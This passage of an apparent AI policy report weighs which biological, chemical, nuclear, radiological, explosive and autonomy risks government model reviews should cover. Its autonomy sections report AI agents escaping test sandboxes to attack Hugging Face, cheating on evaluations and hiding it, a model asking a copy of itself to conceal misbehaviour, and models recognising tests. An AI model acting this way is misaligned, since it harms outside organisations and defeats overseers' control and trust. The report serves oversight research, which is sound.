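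Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. They also aren't evidence about terrorists, since these scientists already had laboratories and training. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Still, these people went to considerable trouble to use American models, through proxies and accounts that hid who they were, so they presumably found the models useful. This is better evidence of help to experts than a test score is, although it doesn't show how much faster their research went or whether it would have led to a weapon.

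### A forecast of the first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) try to imagine how such an attack would happen. They make nine falsifiable predictions and describe two hypothetical attacks. The computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the event they have in mind is an act of terrorism that would pass California's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

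Casper thinks a major attack will happen eventually, and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical ones, because there is less open research on the latter and no major incident so far. The forecast gives officials a reason to prepare, but its short timescale is not a prediction about biological weapons in particular.

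Casper expects attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This is a problem for voluntary review, since the developers most willing to submit a model may be those with the best safeguards. Casper says that removing a model's refusals through further training costs a few thousand dollars at most. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, as they do in cyber, but testing the best closed models would at least give officials some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

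### What officials know and companies don't

Intelligence agencies know things about hostile groups that no company can learn from its own tests. If they discover that a group has a laboratory and trained staff but keeps failing at one stage, government evaluators could check whether a new model solves that problem. A developer that tested undergraduates using the model on a different stage would miss the danger, and officials might not be able to tell the developer why the first stage mattered.

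On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British domestic security service MI5, warned publicly that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). It is unclear from his warning how much the security agencies know, and they could have little private information.

Anthropic points out that AI providers now see activity that even governments don't. In one of its cases, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. The government probably knows more about who wants a weapon and where they are stuck, while the developer knows what people ask its models. This is a good argument for a joint review, but a weaker one for a government test that runs in isolation and returns only a pass or a fail.

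### How much a developer can fix before release

Safeguards have improved most in biology. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a trick that got the first to answer a wide range of forbidden biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. But UK AISI broke through the safeguards of every system it tested, and 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models.

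A developer can block tricks like these during a review lasting a few weeks, and Casper considers the full set of available safeguards quite strong for closed models.

Other changes have to come earlier. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a promising safeguard, but a developer can't do this in the month before launch without training the model again. In October UK AISI found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it. A developer of an open-weight model can therefore do little about a bad test result except withhold the model.

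As in cyber, filters can't distinguish honest users from dangerous ones who ask the same question. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to customers it has checked. A pre-deployment review could help decide which abilities to restrict to those customers. It won't stop a determined user from taking the question to a rival's model, as the platform in Anthropic's first case did automatically.

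### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapon doesn't multiply after its release, so an attacker who wants to kill many people has to make a lot of it. That is difficult because governments control the sale of many of the ingredients, and a large secret workshop is dangerous to the people inside it and hard to hide from the neighbours.

Terrorists have nevertheless had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo, which had failed with biological weapons, attacked the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital. Islamic State later used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. The Tokyo attack would fall well short of OpenAI's severity threshold but would come close to or pass California's.

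The evidence on uplift is thinner for chemical weapons than for biological ones. In UK AISI's tests, models had outperformed experts on chemistry questions by 2025, though by a smaller margin than in biology. There seems to be no chemical equivalent of the laboratory trial with novices. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about harmful compounds, but this doesn't show that the models' answers helped them.

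There is some evidence that safeguards can fail. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave minor help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. A government tester would still want to know that a model behaves worse when using a computer than when answering questions in a chat.

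Toxins are a practical reason to keep the two domains together. They are poisons that living things produce, so they come from biology, but like chemical agents they don't spread from person to person. Two of Anthropic's five cases involved toxin research with largely medical aims. The company's filter let most of that work through because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons. If separate teams tested biology and chemistry, each might leave toxins to the other.

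Chemical weapons belong on the list, but with a lower priority than contagious agents and with their own threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic already assess chemical and biological weapons together, so adding chemical weapons to a biological review should take much less work than setting up a new domain.

### Hands-on skill and public information

Many sceptics argue that laboratory skill is the real barrier and that a chatbot can't teach it. The trial with novices partly supports them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a demonstration than to follow a description.

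But five people with no training completed the core tasks using only the internet, so the barrier isn't absolute even for beginners. More importantly, the barrier doesn't stop people who already have the skill. A trained biologist who lacks knowledge of one narrow field can use a model's advice straight away. Review should therefore test how much a model helps people with some training, and shouldn't treat a result for novices as decisive either way.

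The more immediate danger is that AI models make each stage of a human's biological weapons project a little easier, not that they make a weapon by themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting such a project on its own initiative.

Another objection is that the information is already public, and the evidence on this is mixed. The fourfold improvement in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found was relative to what people could find in public sources, which counts against the objection. The laboratory trial supports it, since people with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as people with models. Anyone who thinks public information makes models harmless should want that trial repeated with the latest models and a larger group, because a second null result would strongly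 support their view.

### Specialised biological models

Some of the most striking results in biology come from models trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people. Models trained on genetic sequences can be small enough to fall below a threshold based on computing power.

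The objection correctly identifies a gap, but it doesn't show that general-purpose models are safe. A specialised model produces a design, but the user still has to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer. A general-purpose model can explain both. It might also make restrictions on specialised tools less useful, if it can rebuild those tools. In October, UK AISI published tests of whether coding agents could do so from limited information.

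Specialised models need their own rules. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological AI tools and screening orders for synthetic genetic material as separate problems. The United States has recently tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whichever model produced the plan. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) also recommends several layers of defence. Model review is one layer, and the others would still be worth having even if every chatbot refused every dangerous request.

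### What CAISI's agreements leave out

A new order might only add paperwork if the government is already testing for biological and chemical risks, and this objection affects the American decision most. CAISI can already run such tests under its agreements with developers. Steph Guerra, a biologist now at RAND, helped build the federal government's ability to test models for national security risks while she worked at NIST.

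Adding biological and chemical weapons to the order would change less than supporters may hope, because both the order and the agreements are voluntary. But it would give the agencies a deadline and a formal biological threshold, bring in models that are strong in biology but weak in cyber, and make the testing less dependent on one small, unsettled office.

The larger difficulty is that reviewers don't have time to run a laboratory trial on every release. The trial with novices took eight weeks, while the order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. Reviewers would have to use quick tests, such as expert questions and planning exercises, and the studies of mid-2025 models show that these can badly overstate what a novice will manage in a laboratory.

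A government could run the slow trials separately, on models already on the market, and use them to learn which quick tests predict real success. Britain is better placed than the United States to do this. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the lab's staff may find it awkward to publish bad news about developers that provide so much of its funding. CAISI's whole budget is far smaller. If Congress or the White House adds biological weapons to the review without paying for laboratory trials, reviewers will have no reliable way to tell whether a model has crossed their threshold.

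## Radiological, nuclear and explosive risks: whether the whole acronym belongs

The AI Action Plan's instructions to CAISI use the acronym CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. The last three have little in common. A nuclear bomb could kill more people at once than any of the others, but a small group would find it almost impossible to make one. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and would probably do more damage to property than to people. Explosives are common in terrorism, and instructions for making them existed before the internet.

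### An acronym for emergency responders

The US military used to group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under the term NBC. Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, traces how responders came to prefer "weapons of mass destruction" and more recently CBRNE. The Canadian forces began to replace NBC with CBRN in 2005 because they were worried about dirty bombs, which are radiological. CEN, Europe's standards body, wrote its *European CBRNE glossary* (2020) for first responders, administrators, industry and researchers.

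The grouping makes sense for a fire crew, which reaches an explosion without knowing whether the smoke contains a poison or radioactive dust. The crew needs one plan for keeping people back, putting on protective clothing and taking readings. How the attacker made the weapon matters little at that point, but it is the main concern for people testing an AI model. They need to know which step stops an attacker and whether the model helps with it, and the answer is different for each hazard.

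Official definitions disagree on whether an ordinary bomb counts. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, reproduces a British definition that includes explosives in the acronym but describes CBRNE terrorism as dispersing CBRN material, with or without explosives. A car bomb containing no such material would seem to fall outside that definition. American criminal law, by contrast, counts ordinary bombs as weapons of mass destruction, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one. An AI law that uses either term should define it.

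### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only governments have built the plants that make weapons-grade material, and they guard their stocks closely. Most terrorist groups would therefore lack the material for a bomb, even if a chatbot explained the design well.

A government with a secret weapons programme could gain more. It may already have uranium but need help running a plant or obtaining parts that other countries refuse to export. Evaluators who asked a model only about bomb design would miss this kind of help.

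A nuclear attack could do so much harm that some testing is justified even if a model makes one only very slightly more likely. The Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people, and many modern weapons are far more powerful. But only officials with security clearances can judge a model's answers about secret weapon designs.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that manages the country's nuclear weapons, found a way to help test Anthropic's Claude without revealing its secrets. Anthropic began working with the agency in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

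The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company's staff could legally see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect classified information, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

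These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true rate of false alarms could be almost 4%. The vast majority of real conversations are harmless, and even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on some of its real traffic, where it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

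None of these figures measures uplift. Anthropic published them without the results of the NNSA's year of red-teaming, which would be more relevant to a decision about release. Officials may have good reasons to keep those results secret. Still, the NNSA now has staff who have red-teamed one company's models and could test other companies' models too. Nuclear weapons belong on the list because the possible harm is extreme, only the government can run a proper test, and it has already done part of the work of setting one up.

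### Radiological weapons

Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so the material for a dirty bomb is easier to get than fissile material. Even so, Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, points out in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that no terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear attack.

A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of how much harm a radiological attack might do. Scavengers broke open a radiation source from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was. Four people died, and officials checked more than 100,000 others for contamination. A deliberate attack on a business district might also kill few people but close its buildings for months. It would probably fall short of California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, but it could pass the alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage if a court counted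 contamination as damage.

A radiological attacker has to obtain a strong radioactive source and survive handling it. Regulators can make sources harder to obtain by checking buyers, tracking sources and replacing radioactive equipment where other machines do the same job. These measures work whether or not the attacker has an AI model. A model might help someone pose as a legitimate buyer, but nobody seems to have published a trial that measures how much this helps.

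Radiological weapons wouldn't justify their own testing team. But officials who can judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons should be able to judge most answers about radiological ones, so adding a few radiological questions to the nuclear test would take little extra work.

### Two bombings in 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The blast caused seven minor injuries and virtually no damage to the hotel (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT*, 2025). Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and, according to MPR News (2025), said he knew of no earlier US case in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular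 device.

OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that ChatGPT had given the man only information that was already public, along with warnings. OpenAI was describing its own product, but its account is plausible. The soldier was also an army special forces Green Beret and may have known more about explosives than most people who ask a chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that McMahill thought the soldier had planned a more damaging attack and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the attack was a reason for concern.

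In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring four other people and destroying the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) adds that officials didn't name the application.

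Prosecutors alleged that a second man had sent the bomber large quantities of an explosive ingredient, stayed with him for two weeks and joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. If so, the bomber had a supplier, a helper and months to practise. The chat records prove that he consulted a model, but they can't show whether he would have failed without it.

Organised groups may be getting more help from chatbots. The researcher Antonia Juelich held nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group. Several described using chatbots for technical help with weapons and attacks, according to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*. They also described training sessions on getting past the chatbots' safeguards, reportedly led by people linked to Islamic State. These accounts are better evidence of sustained use than either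 American case, though they rely on memory and don't measure how much deadlier the group became. Juelich also helped write *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, whose predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

Two of the Government Accountability Office's covert tests involved explosives, and FedScoop reports that experts thought the devices the chatbots suggested would work. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so these tests don't isolate the models' contribution either.

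A chatbot can help a user even when every fact it gives is public because, unlike a manual, it saves time and answers follow-up questions. An uplift trial could measure this help by asking participants to write plans, which bomb-disposal experts could mark without anyone having to build anything.

### Oklahoma City and the threshold of 50 deaths

The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, more than three times California's threshold. A bombing can therefore be severe enough to meet a legal definition of catastrophe, although it would fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's policy.

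Most bombings would fall outside California's law even if they passed the threshold, because its other conditions exclude an ordinary bomb that a person builds with a chatbot's advice, no matter how many people it kills.

The Oklahoma City bombing is much weaker evidence of uplift from AI than of how much harm explosives can do. Breaking Defense lists the bombers' sources as military training, weapons manuals and a novel, so people could evidently cause harm on this scale without AI long before 2021, which OpenAI gives as an example of a baseline.

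Brobst draws the opposite lesson. He compares Oklahoma City with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, whose perpetrators followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine and killed far fewer people, and he attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. If he is right, a chatbot that brought every would-be bomber up to the level of the best informed would make attacks much deadlier. But comparing two attacks can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of other differences, such as the choice of target and the amount of material, and better information doesn't supply thousands of pounds of explosives.

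### Full testing, no testing or a light test

A government could test fully for all five hazards, stop at CBRN, or give explosives a light test and monitor their misuse after release.

The best argument for testing all five is that conventional attacks are common. Brobst notes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks. If such attacks killed 2,000 people a year and AI made them 10% deadlier, another 200 people would die each year, more than were killed in the Oklahoma City bombing. If testing prevented 5% of those extra deaths, it would save ten lives a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the benefit would be $100 million, easily enough to justify a $10 million programme.

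The 5% is the doubtful figure, because an attacker can turn to an open-weight model or a manual if one chatbot refuses to help. If testing prevented only 0.5% of the deaths, the programme would just break even.

Brobst's examples also go beyond explosives. He imagines militants using AI to translate the manual for a captured machine gun, and he cites the 2015 Paris attacks, in which gunmen killed most of the victims. Covering these cases would require a domain for conventional weapons. Evaluators would struggle to set a capability threshold for it, because translating a manual is an ordinary skill that honest users need.

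Limiting review to CBRN, without adding explosives, would keep scarce experts focused on weapons that could kill thousands of people or contaminate a city. It would also match the lists in Europe and California, so developers could prepare one set of tests. Police and regulators already deal with bombings and explosive ingredients. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which suggests officials would have time to notice and respond to a worsening problem.

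This list would include radiological weapons, which terrorists have never successfully used, but leave out the bombs that are killing people now. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, similarly complains that AI companies concentrate on CBRNE, cyber and rogue AI and give too little attention to how terrorists are exploiting their products. Adding explosives to a list of weapons wouldn't fully answer that complaint, since terrorists also use AI for propaganda and recruitment.

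A light test would focus on safeguards, because a developer can still change how readily a finished model helps someone planning a bombing. It could start from a benchmark that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched at the United Nations in July. According to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*, researchers gave 27 models almost 2,400 prompts based on real terrorism cases, and about a third of the responses would have helped a terrorist. They also checked whether the answers gave more than a quick Google search would.

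The benchmark compared a paid, more advanced version of Claude with basic consumer versions of its rivals, so the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. It also used single questions, while a real attacker would ask again. A government could correct both problems and still finish within the 30 days that the American order allows. It would need a few explosives experts to check the most worrying answers, but not a laboratory.

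Monitoring would then supply evidence that a short test can't. Developers could report accounts whose users seem to be planning attacks, and police could record how bombers used AI. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists use generative AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). Such assessments could show whether explosives deserve more attention. For open-weight models, which developers can't monitor, officials would depend on police investigations.

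The light test is the best of the three choices on present evidence, because it checks what developers can most easily fix and takes few experts away from work on deadlier weapons. Officials should say in advance what would move explosives to a full test. One reason would be a planning trial in which people with a model did clearly better than people with only a search engine. Another would be a series of bombings in which investigators concluded that the attackers couldn't have built the devices without a model's help.

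## Autonomy: three different risks under one name

Evaluators who test for cyber or weapons risks mostly measure how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm. A model's autonomy, its ability to carry out long tasks without human help, can lead to harm even if everyone involved means well. Lists of risks use the word for three different things:

- Long tasks: a model that can work alone makes other dangers worse. A criminal who has to guide a model through every step can attack one company at a time, but a criminal whose model needs no guidance can attack dozens.
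- Automated AI research: a developer's models do more of the work of building their successors, so dangerous abilities arrive sooner and people have less time to check them.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot reliably stop or correct it.

A model that excels at long tasks might never exceed its instructions, while a much weaker agent could do damage from a badly secured computer. Cantwell's framework lists automated improvement and loss of control separately, but a heading such as "advanced autonomy" could cover any of the three risks, so evaluators can't tell from it what to test.

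### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Models attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can, which gives a rough human time for each one. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

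chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would finish a 3-hour task 80% of the time and a 48-hour task 20% of the time. UK AISI's cyber figures use the 80% point, so they are shorter than a 50% horizon would be.

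A time horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can run unattended. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The human times used to rate difficulty come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Reliability |
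|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At the limit of the test set |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | About 11 hours | Interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | Interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
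| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the limit of the test set |

METR had the same problem as UK AISI had with its cyber tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not say precisely how much more the model could do. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human completion times for the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the test set it introduced in January (METR, 2026).

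GPT-5.6 Sol has three values because METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR considers none of the three values robust. If a law had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, the same test results would have put the model well below or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

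METR moved to a harder set of tasks in November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

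The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics think the time horizon misleads even where it is precise. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people METR timed was too small and too biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. These are good reasons not to use a time horizon to predict when AI will replace a researcher. It is more useful for comparing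 models, as long as both fail some of the tasks.

A government probably doesn't need a separate threshold for long tasks, because the danger of a model that can work alone for a week depends mainly on the work it does. Evaluators should check whether a model can complete a harmful project alone when earlier models needed a skilled person to guide them. They can do this inside the cyber and biological tests, as UK AISI does with its simulated networks.

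### AI research done by AI

By Anthropic's published measure, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has cited the 26% against it.

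The share of work that Claude leads is a weak measure of risk, because if that work were all routine, new models might arrive hardly any sooner. Anthropic has also set a threshold that measures the danger more directly, which is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI.

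METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Much of the evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. The acceleration is much harder to see without them. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked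 only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change. A government that sees only the models awaiting release could make the same mistake.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubted that they could explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

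Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If half the work of improving a model went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, didn't change, the whole job would take 1/2 + 1/24, or 13/24, of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

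Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. She may be right, but METR's range starts well below two, and if AI caused only 80% of a doubling, its own contribution falls slightly short of one. The index also covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, Anthropic's August conclusion now looks too reassuring. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR read both the public risk report and a private version, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

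A government should worry if it finds that AI has caused a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress. If the pace has doubled, a test result goes out of date in half the time. It should also worry if a model makes important contributions to training its successor without human help. METR's understanding was that models couldn't yet do this, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

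### Agents that attacked real organisations

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

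The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI apparently didn't learn until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic's agents also escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In July, UK AISI also counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests, spread over 10 of 122 runs.

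That is about 8% of runs, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Evaluators could easily miss behaviour this rare in a short test. If each run had an independent 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, they would miss it more than 40% of the time with ten runs and less than 2% of the time with 50.

Evaluators can measure how often agents leave their authorised scope, how often monitoring catches them, and how quickly operators can stop them. If an agent tries something forbidden and triggers an alarm within seconds, the attempt is a useful warning. An action against a real outside system that operators don't notice or can't stop is far more serious, and a single case should halt the tests until someone finds the cause.

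### The case that these were ordinary security failures

Breakthrough Journal gives a less alarming account of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were repeating behavior that training had rewarded. Some cheating had gone unnoticed during training, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited compute and a poorly secured environment. On this view, the attack is not evidence that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic argued similarly in a letter to Congress that its own incidents were mainly a result of misconfiguration, though thezvi notes that it later walked the letter back.

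The training explanation is plausible, but it doesn't remove the risk. Loss of control happens when an agent exceeds its authority and nobody can reliably stop it, whether or not the agent has intentions. If training can teach agents to cheat and hide it without the developer noticing, the same could happen with the next model. Better security would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what they had learned to do.

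Misconfiguration is also a poor excuse if it keeps happening. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI employ some of the world's most experienced testers, and all three had agents take unsanctioned actions within a few months. A government shouldn't assume that the next test environment will be secure.

The sceptics' account should still influence how a government spends its money. If weak containment turned bad habits into a real attack, a few good security engineers could prevent more harm this year than a long study of deception in AI models.

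### Models that recognise a test

Models before GPT-6.2 Astra also showed signs of recognising a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI to train its o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

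However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests and might not carry over to ordinary use.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

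Taken alone, this reasoning would make every result alarming, since even good behaviour would be suspicious. Evaluators can get around this with evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's everyday work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. They can also find out whether the developer has penalised the model for what it writes in its reasoning, which might teach it to hide its intentions. METR concludes that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't settle the question, because evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

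### A check before internal use

Anthropic's unreleased models were already speeding up its research, so a check just before public release would have come too late, as it would have for Hugging Face. One remedy is to review a model before the developer's own staff start using it. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. California already has a weak form of this. SB 53, as the Legislature passed it, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

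An internal checkpoint could cause long delays. If the government had held each of Anthropic's three unreleased models for 30 days, the holds would have totaled 90 days in about four months. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome that, but companies would fight it. A hold of a few days would be easier to accept, but evaluators couldn't measure much in that time. METR says a time-horizon evaluation alone typically takes at least one to two weeks.

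Even a review before internal use would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because developers have to test a model's abilities before anyone can decide whether their staff may use it. The first checkpoint should therefore cover the test environment. Before a test for dangerous capabilities begins, an outside security engineer could check whether the agents can reach real systems, who is watching them and how quickly someone can shut them down. UK AISI's July runs show that government testers should have to pass the same check.

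### Assessors inside the company

An assessor who works inside the company can follow what happens between checkpoints, each of which shows only one day. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers some experience to build on. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea.

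METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's data were separate from that plan but are the best evidence so far of what such assessors could do. METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It found an acceleration that the company's public report had understated and that no test of a finished model would have revealed.

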